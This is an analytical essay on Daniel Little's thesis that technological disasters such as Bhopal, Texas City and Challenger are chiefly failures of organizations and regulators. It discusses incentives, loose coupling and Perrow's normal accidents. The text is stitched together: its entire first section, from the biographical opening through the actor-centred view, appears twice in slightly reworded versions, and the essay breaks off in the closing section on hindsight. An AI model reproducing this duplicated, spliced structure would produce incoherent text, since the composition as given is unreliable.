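# Daniel Little's view that technological disasters are failures of organizations and institutions

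## What Little claims and the theory of organizations behind it

Daniel Little (born 1949) is an American philosopher of social science who holds that large technological disasters are usually failures of organizations, meaning the companies that design and run a dangerous technology and the agencies that regulate it. He has argued this since 2008, mostly in short posts about chemical plants, aircraft, oil rigs and nuclear reactors on his blog, Understanding Society. He is chancellor emeritus and professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. Little, Bulle and Di Iorio's *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism* lists Marx, the philosophy of history and the ethics of economic development among his other subjects. He is not an engineer or an accident investigator, and he works mainly from other people's case studies. In *Philosophy and the study of technology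 failure* (2018), he suggests that a philosopher can help by judging how much weight each kind of cause deserves, since specialists tend to study the different kinds separately.

### The thesis

Little set out the thesis in March 2008, in *Explaining technology failure*. He thinks people stop too early when they blame a disaster on a faulty design, an operator's mistake or an unlucky run of small faults, as they commonly do. One of his examples is Bhopal, the Indian city where a Union Carbide pesticide plant released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. Little puts the deaths at between 16,000 and 30,000. Drawing on a case study by Paul Shrivastava, he traces the release to persistent failures in training the plant's operators, supervising them and checking their work.

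Little returned to Bhopal ten years later in *System safety* (2018), drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. The problems she lists at the plant include gauges out of service, deficient alarms, a poor response to earlier safety audits, a shortage of oxygen masks, and cost cutting that hurt maintenance and staffing. In her judgement, the maintenance worker involved played a minor part. The plant had drifted, one decision at a time, to a point where any slight error could set off a major accident.

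By May 2023, in *Sources of technology failure*, Little had sorted the causes into four kinds. System failures start in the technology, when parts interact in ways that operators cannot follow or designers make a mistake. At BP's Texas City refinery, for example, a gauge could not show how high the liquid had risen. Organizational dysfunctions include cost cuts ordered from headquarters, poor training, conflicting priorities, and messages that don't get from one unit to another. Behavioural shortcomings are lapses by particular people, such as a control-room supervisor who is distracted at the end of a shift and forgets to tell the next one something important, or an inspector who takes a shortcut and certifies an unsafe process. Regulatory shortcomings are weaknesses in the agencies that should catch these problems, such as too little money, too few powers, or too close a relationship with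 the industry.

So Little's account still includes engineering faults. He says that most or all of the four kinds often contribute to a disaster. The borders between them are not sharp. His behavioural shortcomings include inspectors who give in to pressure from management and staff who have an incentive to hide their near-misses, but both seem at least as much organizational as behavioural. The scheme works better as a checklist for investigators than as a way to divide blame.

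Little plainly asserts that organizational factors are present in nearly every disaster. In 2008 he wrote that technology failures "almost always" have a crucial social dimension, and in *System safety* he says "usually". He is more cautious about a stronger claim that is easily confused with this one, that organizational factors are the root cause. He wrote in 2008 that root causes can "often" be traced to deficient organizations. In the 2018 post on philosophy, he said he expected his research to find that a systemic organizational defect is "a pervasive and often unrecognized cause of accidents".

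Little comes close to making the strongest claim, that changing organizations is the best way to prevent the next disaster, but he doesn't quite make it. In 2008 he wrote that safe technologies will exist only inside safe organizations, which makes good organization necessary but does not rank it against other remedies. In 2018 he wrote that improving organizations can make disasters less frequent, which means that the remedy works, but not that it works best. He also gives an example where another remedy looks better. In a nuclear processing plant, two batches of radioactive solution can start a chain reaction if they come too close together. Managers could train and supervise the workers more strictly, but engineers could also store the solutions in containers that cannot physically come near each other. Little grants that this would make the accident virtually impossible. An organization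 still has to decide to buy the containers, but if every good engineering decision counts as good organization, we can no longer compare changing organizations with other remedies.

The mildest claim raises a similar worry. In *Pervasive organizational and regulatory failures* (2019), Little found at least five stories of organizational or regulatory failure in one day's business section of the New York Times: the Boeing 737 MAX, Volkswagen and Audi's cheating on diesel emissions, surveillance equipment that Cisco allegedly sold knowing of a security flaw, house-building in flood zones, and DeepMind's use of British patient records. He wrote that once you are sensitized to these failures, "you see them everywhere". That may be so, but every technology is run by some organization and every organization has flaws, so anyone who looks for a flaw after a disaster will find one. To show that the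 flaw mattered, one would need to know how often organizations with the same flaw avoid disaster.

In *Organizational dysfunction* (2017), Little distinguishes failure, which is a bad outcome, from dysfunction, which lies in an organization's design and culture. The Tylenol poisonings of 1982 were a failure without a dysfunction, because an outsider had tampered with the medicine. Dysfunction can also exist without a disaster. In *Organizations and dysfunction* (2019), he writes that a safety agency is dysfunctional if it protects the public less well than it might. This is useful because one could, in principle, identify the dysfunction before an accident and then see what happens.

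### The actor-centred view

Little sets out the theory behind this thesis in his book *A New Social Ontology of Government*, which he summarizes, with long extracts, in a 2020 post of the same title. Social ontology is the study of what social things such as states, firms and laws consist of. Little argues that government consists of people in roles, who have their own beliefs, interests, loyalties and emotions, and whose job descriptions never fully control what they do. On his view, explaining what an agency does requires explaining what the people in it are disposed to do in their circumstances. Little applies this actor-centred view to companies as well.

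Its main consequence is that nobody is fully in charge. Little's example is the US Commerce Department, which tries to promote exports of American technology, including nuclear technology, while other agencies, and another part of the same department, try to stop the spread of technology with military uses. The president has authority over the cabinet and Congress writes the laws, but in Little's phrase there is no "master executive" who could coordinate all these activities. People can fix a contradiction when it becomes glaring, but others will follow.

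Little's explanation relies mainly on two ideas from the study of organizations. The first is the principal-agent problem. Someone who delegates work (the principal) has difficulty getting the person who does it (the agent) to serve the principal's goals, because the agent has other interests and knows more about the work. Little illustrates this in *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022), which discusses archival research by Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich on Stalin's industrial ministries from the 1930s to the 1950s. The leadership set output targets and punished managers who missed them. The managers knew far more than the leadership about what their factories could produce, and they used that knowledge to bargain for easy targets. They also made side deals with one another and misreported what went wrong. Heavier punishment made matters worse by giving them more reason to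 conceal problems. If a dictatorship with those powers could not get its orders carried out, a chief executive or an agency head should not expect that issuing orders will be enough. Little thinks the Soviet planners' troubles had much in common with those of the US Environmental Protection Agency and General Motors.

The other idea is loose coupling, meaning that an organization's units are weakly linked, so orders and information pass between them imperfectly. One department may know of a hazard while another carries on as before, even though no one has lied or disobeyed.

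Little therefore concludes that poor communication, botched execution, short attention spans and even corruption are as natural to organizations as friction is to machines. He still thinks governments have a kind of collective agency, but it depends on the plans and activities of the people in their various units and tends to be "myopic and unsteady".

I find the comparison with friction attractive, but it explains less than it seems to.

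## What Little claims and the theory of organizations behind it

Daniel Little (born 1949) is an American philosopher of social science who holds that large technological disasters are usually failures of organizations, meaning the companies that design and run a dangerous technology and the agencies that regulate it. He has argued this since 2008, mostly in short posts on his blog, Understanding Society, about chemical plants, aircraft, oil rigs and nuclear reactors. He is chancellor emeritus and professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan-Dearborn. *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism* (Little, Bulle and Di Iorio) lists Marx, the philosophy of history and the ethics of economic development among his other subjects. He works mainly from other people's case studies rather than investigating accidents himself. In *Philosophy and the study of technology failure*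 (2018), he suggests that a philosopher can help by judging how much weight each kind of cause deserves, since specialists tend to study them separately.

### The thesis

Little set out the thesis in March 2008, in *Explaining technology failure*. He thinks the common explanations for a disaster, which blame a faulty design, an operator's mistake or an unlucky run of small faults, stop too early. One of his examples is the 1984 release of toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which he says killed between 16,000 and 30,000 people. Somebody had to train and supervise the people who operated the plant and check their work. Drawing on a case study by Paul Shrivastava, Little traces the release to persistent failures in those tasks.

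Little wrote about Bhopal again ten years later, in *System safety* (2018), drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. The problems she lists at the plant include gauges out of service, deficient alarms, a poor response to earlier safety audits, a shortage of oxygen masks, and cost cutting that hurt maintenance and staffing. She judges that the maintenance worker involved played a minor part. Successive decisions had gradually brought the plant to a point where any slight error could set off a major accident.

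By May 2023, in *Sources of technology failure*, Little had sorted the causes into four kinds. What he calls system failures start in the technology. Parts interact in ways that operators cannot follow, or the designers made a mistake, as with the gauge at BP's Texas City refinery that could not show how high the liquid had risen. Organizational dysfunctions include cost reduction ordered from headquarters, poor training, conflicting priorities, and messages that never reach other units. Behavioural shortcomings are the lapses of particular people, such as a control-room supervisor who is distracted at the end of a shift and forgets to tell the next one something important, or an inspector who takes a shortcut and certifies an unsafe process. Regulatory shortcomings are weaknesses in the agencies that should catch these problems, such as too little money, too few powers, or ties to the industry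 that are too close.

So engineering faults remain part of Little's account. He thinks that most or all of the four kinds often contribute to the same disaster, and the kinds overlap. The behavioural shortcomings he lists include inspectors who give in to pressure from management and staff who have an incentive to hide their near-misses, but both seem at least as much organizational as behavioural. The scheme works better as a checklist for investigators than as a way to divide blame.

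Little plainly asserts that organizational factors are present in nearly every disaster. In 2008 he wrote that technology failures "almost always" have a crucial social dimension, and in *System safety* he wrote "usually". He hedges on the stronger claim that organizational factors are the root cause. In 2008 he wrote that sociologists can "often" trace root causes to deficient organizations. In the 2018 post on philosophy, he called a systemic organizational defect a pervasive and often unrecognized cause of accidents, but he offered this as what he expected his research to find.

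Little comes close to the strongest claim, that changing organizations is the best way to prevent the next disaster, but does not quite make it. In 2008 he wrote that safe technologies will exist only inside safe organizations, and in 2018 that improving organizations can make disasters less frequent. The first statement implies that good organization is necessary and the second that improving it works, but he does not rank it against other remedies in either. He also gives a case where another remedy looks better. In a nuclear processing plant, two batches of radioactive solution that come too close together can start a chain reaction. Managers could train and supervise the workers more strictly, but engineers could also store the solutions in containers that cannot physically come near each other, and Little grants that this design makes the accident virtually impossible. An organization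 still has to decide to buy the containers, but if every good engineering decision counts as good organization, the claim that changing organizations works best no longer conflicts with the claim that better engineering does.

The mildest claim raises a similar worry. In *Pervasive organizational and regulatory failures* (2019), Little found at least five stories that fitted it in one day's business section of the New York Times: the Boeing 737 MAX, the diesel emissions cheating at Volkswagen and Audi, video surveillance technology that Cisco allegedly sold knowing of a security flaw, house-building in flood zones, and DeepMind's use of British patient records. Once you are sensitized to these failures, he wrote, "you see them everywhere". Perhaps so, but people run every technology through some organization, and every organization has flaws, so anyone who looks for a flaw after a disaster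 will find one. To show that the flaw mattered, one would need to know how often organizations with the same flaw avoid disasters.

In *Organizational dysfunction* (2017), Little separates failure, which is a bad outcome, from dysfunction, which lies in an organization's design and culture. The Tylenol poisonings of 1982 were a failure without a dysfunction, because an outsider had tampered with the medicine. Dysfunction can also exist without a disaster. In *Organizations and dysfunction* (2019), he writes that a safety agency is dysfunctional if it protects the public less well than it might. This distinction helps because one could in principle identify a dysfunction before any accident and then see whether an accident follows.

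### The actor-centred view

Little sets out the theory behind this thesis in his book *A New Social Ontology of Government*, which he summarizes, with long extracts, in a 2020 post of the same title. Social ontology is the study of what social things such as states, firms and laws consist of. In Little's view, a government consists of people in roles. They have their own beliefs, interests and emotions, and their job descriptions don't fully determine what they do. Explaining what an agency does therefore requires explaining what the people in it are disposed to do in their circumstances. This is the actor-centred view, which Little also applies to companies.

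Its main consequence is that nobody is fully in charge. Little's example is the US Commerce Department, which promotes exports of American technology, some of it nuclear, while other agencies and another part of the same department try to stop the spread of technology with military uses. The president has authority over the cabinet and Congress writes the laws, but there is no "master executive", in Little's phrase, who could coordinate all these activities. Officials can fix a particular contradiction when it becomes glaring, but new ones will arise.

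Much of the explanation rests on the principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates work (the principal) has difficulty getting the person who does it (the agent) to serve the principal's goals, because the agent has other interests and knows more about the work. Little illustrates this with Stalin's economy. In *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022) he discusses archival research by Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich on the industrial ministries of the 1930s to 1950s. The leadership set output targets and punished managers who missed them. The managers knew far more about their own factories than the leadership did, and they used that knowledge to get easy targets. They also made side deals with one another and misreported what went wrong. Heavier punishment made matters worse because it gave them more reason to conceal problems. If a dictatorship with those powers could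 not make managers carry out its orders, a chief executive or an agency head should not expect to do it just by sending instructions. Little sees much in common among the troubles of the Soviet planners, the US Environmental Protection Agency and General Motors.

He also relies on the idea of loose coupling, which means that an organization's units are weakly linked, so orders and information pass between them imperfectly. One department may know of a hazard while another carries on as before, even if no one has lied or disobeyed.

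Little concludes that poor communication, botched execution, short attention spans and even corruption are as natural to organizations as friction is to machines. He still thinks organizations can act, and that governments have a kind of collective agency. But that agency depends on the plans and activities of the people in a government's various units, and it tends to be short-sighted and unsteady.

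The comparison with friction is good but limited, because if every large organization has this friction, the friction alone cannot explain why one refinery burns and another does not.

### Why dysfunctions persist

Little remarked in 2017 that when a piano is out of tune, the pianist and the audience insist on a tuner, but when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission persistently fails to enforce its own rules, nothing happens. He gave three reasons for this in *Organizations and dysfunction* in April 2019.

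An arrangement that harms the public may suit somebody else. A chemical plant without an authoritative safety officer is dysfunctional from the point of view of its workers and neighbours, but owners who care mainly about profit may think they are better off without one. Little finds something similar in Thomas Misa's history of American steel. US Steel dominated its market and neglected research, and many of its competitors liked the resulting stability enough to testify for the company in court. The damage became clear only when European and Japanese producers competed with better technology.

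Sometimes, too, executives couldn't correct the fault even if they wanted to, because the organization is too complex and too loosely coupled to reform thoroughly. In other cases, a powerful faction has built its own goals around the dysfunctional feature and defends it. On this view, an organization's structure is roughly the result of what its founders, managers, experts and workers have each managed to get out of it, and no part of that process aims at public safety.

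Little had earlier hypothesized that an organizational failure gets fixed only if somebody with influence can observe it, it can be traced to features of the organization, and the powerful people involved gain by fixing it. Soviet collective farming met the first two conditions but not the third, since the public had no leverage over the ministries, and it stayed broken until the USSR collapsed. A fault that reduces a company's profits should be more likely to get fixed, because shareholders will notice. By the same reasoning, a fault whose only effect is a somewhat higher chance of a rare catastrophe is the sort most likely to persist, because there may be nothing to observe for years and meanwhile it saves money.

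### Perrow's normal accidents

Little often cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who is also the source of a serious objection to Little's view. Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", a line Little quotes in *High reliability organizations* (2019). By "the system", Perrow meant mainly the technology and the way its parts fit together.

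Tight coupling and complex interaction make a technology dangerous in this way. In a tightly coupled technology, the parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before operators can diagnose it. Perrow explains in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that nobody can delay or reorder the steps of a tightly coupled process, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Little gives the example of a reactor in which a pump fails, a valve sticks, and the uncooled fuel boils the water away in less than a minute. In a technology with complex interaction, the parts affect one another along paths that loop and cross. For example, A influences B, C and D, then B and D act back on A, while a change in C makes D behave unexpectedly. Operators see the symptoms but cannot tell which fault came first.

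Perrow expects a technology with both properties to have accidents sooner or later, however good the staff, and he calls these normal accidents. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. According to the publisher's account of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. There is no obvious organizational cure either, because the two properties require different kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds at once and in the prescribed way, while complex interaction requires discretion on the spot. Perrow doubts that one organization can provide both. If he is right, there is a limit to what Little's remedy can achieve.

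Little incorporates Perrow's point into his 2023 scheme, which lists tight coupling and complex interaction under system failures, one of four kinds of cause. The scheme doesn't settle how much Perrow's theory explains. Little gives a more substantial answer in *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), where he borrows from Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who writes case studies of industrial accidents. Hopkins argues that managers do not need to foresee every strange chain of events, because a great many chains lead to the same few outcomes. A reactor can lose its coolant in countless ways, but operators can prepare the procedure they need for loss of coolant in advance.

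Hopkins treats the growth of complexity in a similar way. Old refineries are hard to understand because people have modified them for longer than anyone now working there can remember. Perrow takes this as a reason to think accidents are inevitable, while Hopkins thinks it means the organization should carry out a formal hazard review every time someone alters the plant. At Longford, Esso had skipped this review for part of the plant. Whether an organization does these reviews depends on budgets, staffing and priorities, which are the kinds of factors Little emphasizes.

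This approach deals fairly well with hazards that somebody has already identified, but much less well with those nobody has thought of. Dulac, Marais and Leveson, in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, call Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic". Little is more guarded. Some researchers believe that certain organizations, with strong leadership on safety, built-in redundancy and constant training, run hazardous technologies with very few accidents. In December 2019 Little treated it as an open question whether such high-reliability organizations really exist. Perrow later wrote about why regulatory organizations fail, so he and Little are closer than the slogan about Three Mile Island suggests. Little can still claim that better organizations make disasters less frequent despite the objection, but not that they could prevent disasters altogether.

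### Whether organizations have properties of their own

The other challenge comes from philosophy, and Little has changed his mind about it. If an organization is only people and their relations, we should be able to explain its failures through those people. But accident reports constantly mention things like a company's safety culture, which seem to outlast any particular employee. Philosophers call a property emergent when the whole has it but the parts do not, and some add that facts about the parts cannot explain it.

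For years Little was wary of the idea of emergence. In *Why emergence?* (2014) he preferred a few limited assumptions about systems to what he called an "open-ended concept". When Leveson described safety as an emergent property, he took her, in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), to mean only that no single component is safe or unsafe by itself, and that the components and their arrangement still explain the safety of the whole. His wariness was harder to sustain by *System effects* (2018), where he discussed outcomes such as grade inflation at elite universities and the rise in industrial errors at the end of a shift. He argued that incentives and opportunities lead normal people to produce these outcomes, and added, when comparing whole economic systems, that one could swap the people and still get the same result.

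In 2023, Little gave up ontological individualism, a view he had long defended, which holds that the actions, thoughts and mental frameworks of individuals constitute everything social. In January, in *is ontological individualism still a viable social ontology*, he noted that individuals acquire their motives and ways of reasoning from the institutions they grow up and work in, so it is hard to see why the individual should count as more basic. By August, in *a curious convergence between social ontology and process metaphysics*, he wrote that the picture of social entities sitting on top of individuals was "no longer convincing to me". He now thinks that people and structures continually shape each other and that neither is more basic.

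Eleven days later he applied this to organizations, in *Are organizations emergent?* (2023). He imagines two chemical plants, Alpha and Beta, which make similar products by similar processes but have different owners. Alpha has a history of fires, small explosions and broken equipment, and Beta does not. Investigators find that Alpha has repeatedly cut costs and staff and trains people badly, while Beta has spent properly on staff, training and maintenance. Supervisors at Beta believe that their executives would want them to interrupt production over an odd temperature reading, but supervisors at Alpha do not. Over decades, the staff at both plants turn over completely. The new people learn how things are done, and the difference in accident rates continues, although nobody at Alpha ever wanted an accident. Little concludes that the two plants have properties of their own, which are emergent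 in a moderate and, as he says, fairly mundane sense.

Alpha and Beta are invented, so the example clarifies the idea but does not show that real plants behave this way. An individualist could also answer that the persistence is no mystery, because experienced workers train new ones and the same owner keeps setting the same budget. A reader of the blog objected that the owner's priorities lie outside the plant and so are not a property of it. This matters because a new plant manager cannot do much about the problem if the parent company is the cause.

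Little still thinks the 2020 book's observations about principal-agent problems and conflicting priorities are accurate, and says he has moved away only from a "strictly" actor-centred approach. The change mostly strengthens his thesis about disasters. It explains why some organizations remain more dangerous than others, which the comparison with friction did not. It also implies that replacing the supervisors at Alpha would achieve very little if the new ones worked under the same budgets, training and expectations.

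In *A more pluralistic analytical sociology* (2026), Little reports a talk in Turin at which he described organizations as having "relatively autonomous causal properties". He was criticizing analytical sociology, a school whose founders want to replace claims of this kind with explanations based on mechanisms at the level of individuals. Sociologists of that school told him that he had overstated their individualism and that they were more open-minded than he supposed. Little was glad to hear that the younger ones were, but he did not think he had misread the founders.

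## How incentives and lost information cause accidents inside a company

Little's invented plants, Alpha and Beta, have different accident rates because their owners spend differently and their supervisors have different ideas of what the executives want. His posts repeatedly describe three ways such differences cause accidents. Managers put output and cost ahead of safety, people pursue interests that differ from the organization's, and information about a hazard doesn't reach the person who could act on it.

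### Production pressure and the manager's bonus

Production pressure is pressure from owners or managers to meet output, schedule and cost targets at the expense of safety. When headquarters asks for savings, the plant manager cuts maintenance, training or staffing, which does no visible harm at first. Equipment then fails more often, and fewer experienced people are around to notice. Investigating an anomaly may require stopping the plant, which has a known, immediate cost, while continuing to run usually costs nothing. Little wrote on Understanding Society in 2023 that this pressure leads top managers to resist shutdowns, and that some senior managers lack the technical knowledge to tell which alarm could signal a catastrophe.

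A firm that counted its expected losses would still stop the plant if the risk were high enough. But a manager makes the decision, and because of the principal-agent problem, the manager may count different losses than the firm would. In an example with invented numbers, keeping the plant running carries a 0.1% chance of an accident.

| | Stop the plant | Run on |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | loses $1 million | expects to lose $2 million (0.1% of $2 billion) |
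| Manager | loses a $20,000 bonus | expects to lose $500 (0.1% of $500,000) |

The firm should stop, but the manager does better by continuing. Stopping benefits the firm whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.05% ($1 million divided by $2 billion), but it benefits the manager only when the chance is above 4% ($20,000 divided by $500,000). Between those two figures, a manager who thinks only of money will take a risk that the owners would refuse.

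Experience won't necessarily correct this. A manager who takes the same gamble a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing an accident, and will probably get a reputation for efficiency. Punishment is impractical, because with a 0.1% chance of an accident, the manager would have to stand to lose $20 million for stopping to be worthwhile. It would be much easier to pay the bonus whether or not the plant stops.

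Real managers seldom know the odds, and most of them care whether their workers die. The example shows only that pay can encourage bad decisions even when nobody wants an accident or is unusually reckless.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance, and for over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. It shot out of the top, formed a cloud of vapour and caught fire. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the stack.

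In his short account, Little says that the level gauge could measure only up to the permitted height of about ten feet, and that operators routinely ignored the alarm. The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) 2007 final report broadly supports him, but the gauge was worse than he suggests. It covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower, and it kept giving plausible readings after the liquid rose above that span. Between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., the reading fell from 97% to 79% of the span while the tower was filling. Shortly after 1 p.m., the liquid was 158 feet high and the gauge showed 7.9 feet.

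It is also a little unfair to say that the operators ignored the alarms. One alarm came on at 3:09 in the morning and stayed on until the explosion, but a backup alarm never sounded. Operators deliberately kept the level high during startups because a sudden drop could cut the flow to a furnace and damage it. The level had gone above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the startups of the previous five years. When an alarm comes on at most startups and no harm follows, operators soon stop treating it as a warning.

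Supervisors knew before the startup that the gauge was faulty, but decided there was too little time in the schedule to repair it. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them the unit was starting and there was no time for more testing. The supervisor then initialled the form to confirm that the checks were complete.

The cost cuts had begun much earlier. BP's own analysis found that between 1992 and 1999 the refinery had cut its fixed costs by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. BP set targets for further 25% cuts in 1999 and 2005, although the refinery's manager got part of the second reversed. The central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns. The head of another BP refinery considered the 1999 cut unsafe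 and refused to carry it out in full, so managers had some room to resist.

Bonuses at Texas City roughly followed the pattern of the illustrative example. Cost counted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure was the rate of personal injuries. Until 2003, bonuses had also depended on the share of corrective actions on major hazards that the site finished on time. After BP dropped this measure from the formula, the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to the change. A lot else was going wrong at the refinery in those years, so the change in bonuses may not explain the whole drop. Consultants who surveyed the workforce just before the accident heard that managers found it more acceptable to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

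Staff had failed to follow established procedures, and BP at first stressed this in its own final report, as EHS Today reported in *BP* (2005). But the CSB found that most startups in the previous five years had also departed from the written procedures, and managers had done nothing about it.

### How information gets lost

Some information at Texas City did not pass between units, which is what Little means by loose coupling. That morning, shift directors left a meeting understanding that the tower would not start, because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the operators. The lead operator who had begun filling the tower overnight had left about an hour early, and the logbook entry for the next shift was a single vague line. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Little lists Texas City under behavioural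 shortcomings, but BP had no rule about what one shift must tell the next.

Distance can have the same effect. In 1998 an Esso gas plant exploded at Longford, Australia. Little's *Ethical disasters* (2019) repeats Andrew Hopkins's finding that Esso had earlier moved its engineers from the plant to a remote corporate headquarters to save money. Hopkins thinks this contributed to the explosion. The move left the operators with fewer people nearby who could explain a strange reading.

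People also hide information on purpose, as Stalin's factory managers did when punishments grew heavier. Little adds on Understanding Society that the central offices had too few staff to check what managers told them. He largely blames the same behaviour for the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, when farm directors and regional officials hid the effects of collectivization from Beijing. Bosses usually learn of mistakes from the people who made them, so punishing mistakes also discourages people from reporting them.

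After a run of accidents in 2004, the manager of the Texas City refinery increased punishment for breaking rules to create what he called a "culture of discipline". The policy exempted genuine mistakes, but the CSB found that the site's March 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". This fear may well have existed before the policy, but the policy can't have reduced it.

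People also shape information to please their superiors. In his post *What the boss wants to hear*, on Understanding Society, Little discusses David Halberstam's history of the Vietnam War, which describes how the Defense Department produced facts to suit what the president wanted to hear. At BP, staff at each level combined the refineries' safety reports into a shorter one for the level above. The 2004 report that reached the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety performance and left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

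A bad measure can mislead people even when everyone reports honestly. Little complains that executives call safety their first priority and then look at days lost to injury. These counts mostly pick up falls, cuts and strains. They are popular partly because such injuries are common enough to give a manager a new number every month, but they are a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. In *The power of case studies in system safety* (2020), which draws on Hopkins's work, Little writes that safety experts agree the far larger hazard lies in the system as a whole. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) reviewed research on industries whose injury rates had stopped improving. They noted that large fatal accidents in these industries sometimes come as a surprise and seem unconnected with how safety had been measured.

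In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a senior executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Leaks and other releases at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

Lost information explains only part of the Texas City explosion, however, because much of the information about the danger reached BP's senior managers. In February 2005 the refinery's managers told two BP vice-presidents about the poor equipment, the budget cuts and the unfinished safety work. The business plan of 15 March, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months. BP's leaders had considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The CSB cites Hopkins's observation that somebody in the organization usually knows of the danger, but the people in charge either do not hear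 of it or do not act. Better reporting can correct only the first of these failures.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had argued against launching in such cold weather. In the best-known version, NASA managers knew the launch was risky, gave in to schedule pressure and broke the safety rules. If that version is right, the accident fits the incentive account well.

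Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, found that the records do not support this version. She describes her findings in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), which draws on thousands of pages of interviews and engineering documents. O-ring damage first appeared in 1981, when the engineers had expected none. They thought they had fixed the cause, and the next flight showed no damage. When damage recurred, tests showed that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, so they classified the design as an acceptable risk. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage, justifying it each time with more sophisticated tests. Vaughan calls this normalizing a deviation. The engineers did it by following the rules, and their assessments went through four levels of critical review, the last with 150 people taking part. The reviews may even have made things worse,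 because engineers fixed each problem before the case went up a level, so the next reviewers saw stronger evidence for flying.

In the terms of the illustrative example, these engineers had the odds wrong, and their pay was irrelevant. A manager who believes that the chance of an accident is one in 100,000 will keep operating, even if they own the whole firm, because that is the right decision at those odds. Changing the manager's bonus would not change that decision.

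Vaughan still thinks production pressure mattered. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising it would roughly pay for itself, and its budget assumed a launch rate it never achieved. Delay was "out of the question" unless the data clearly showed a serious threat. So the schedule was affecting what counted as enough proof of danger long before the eve of the Challenger launch.

Information was also lost the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish their charts before fuelling began and sent them without discussing them together. Some of the data contradicted their recommendation not to launch below 53°F, and NASA's managers attacked the analysis. Thiokol then left the conference call, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When NASA asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The engineers still objected,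 and some people at the other two sites were preparing to cancel the launch, but neither group knew about the other.

Little's view can accommodate most of this. The actor-centred view explains conduct through beliefs as well as interests, and his first post on the subject, in 2008, mentioned poor communication and excessive deference as explanations of the Challenger disaster. In a January 2022 post on Understanding Society, he explains a failure with hardly any reference to self-interest. The post discusses Marc Bloch's account of the French defeat in 1940. Bloch thought the French commanders were unable to think in terms of a new kind of war, and Little connects this with a strict separation between staff officers and those at the front. But when Little proposes remedies, he tends to return to the idea that the main problem is a conflict of interest, and that idea fits the evidence here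 less well.

### Little's remedies

In *Empowering the safety officer?* (2018), Little argues for a safety officer who is outside the normal chain of command and can stop an operation. Because the officer is responsible only for safety, they can raise concerns that other managers would hesitate to raise. Little thinks there is a good chance that such an officer would have halted the Challenger launch.

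That is plausible for the final night, because an officer with the authority to question everyone could have found out that the engineers still objected. It is less plausible for the previous five years, when an officer would probably have drawn the same conclusion from the tests as all the other reviewers did.

The case for the officer is stronger at Texas City, because people there saw the danger. The manager of the refinery's process safety group repeatedly warned the plant's leaders, but the group's measures did not count towards bonuses, and the startup went ahead without the formal safety review it should have had. Safety staff who can only give advice do not meet Little's requirement. But an officer with real power who loses nothing by stopping work, and is blamed for an accident, has a reason to stop at almost any risk, including risks below 0.05%, where the firm in the example would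 be right to carry on. Owners will therefore be tempted to limit the officer's power or appoint someone accommodating.

Little also recommends letting any member of a team call a halt, as some hospitals do in surgery, so that the operation benefits from everyone's expertise. He doubts this would work everywhere. In several cases in James Mahaffey's history of nuclear accidents, workers made things worse by improvising, so in a nuclear plant Little would have the safety officer enforce the set procedures.

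His other proposal is to have executives study accidents. In 2020 he suggested a week-long course of detailed cases and simulations, and in 2023 he suggested that the world would be safer if the leaders and staff of risky enterprises had each read four to six case studies. His evidence is that his graduate students learned to analyse disasters well, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they will run safer plants.

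BP's record gives some reason to doubt that studying past accidents prevents new ones. After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, British government investigators warned the company to pay more attention to major hazards. According to the CSB, BP's leaders passed the lessons on to their refineries but did not make sure that anyone acted on them. In late 2004, supervisors at Texas City were shown photographs of the 23 workers who had died there in 30 years, and the action items that followed were mostly about obeying work rules. Studying accidents seems more likely to help when people misread the evidence, as they did before the Challenger accident, than at a refinery where people read it correctly but had no money to act on it.

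### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from disasters. In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues compared the investigations of twelve disasters in different industries and found very similar organizational and cultural precursors. The pattern is therefore probably not peculiar to refineries or spacecraft. But the comparison included no organizations that had avoided disaster.

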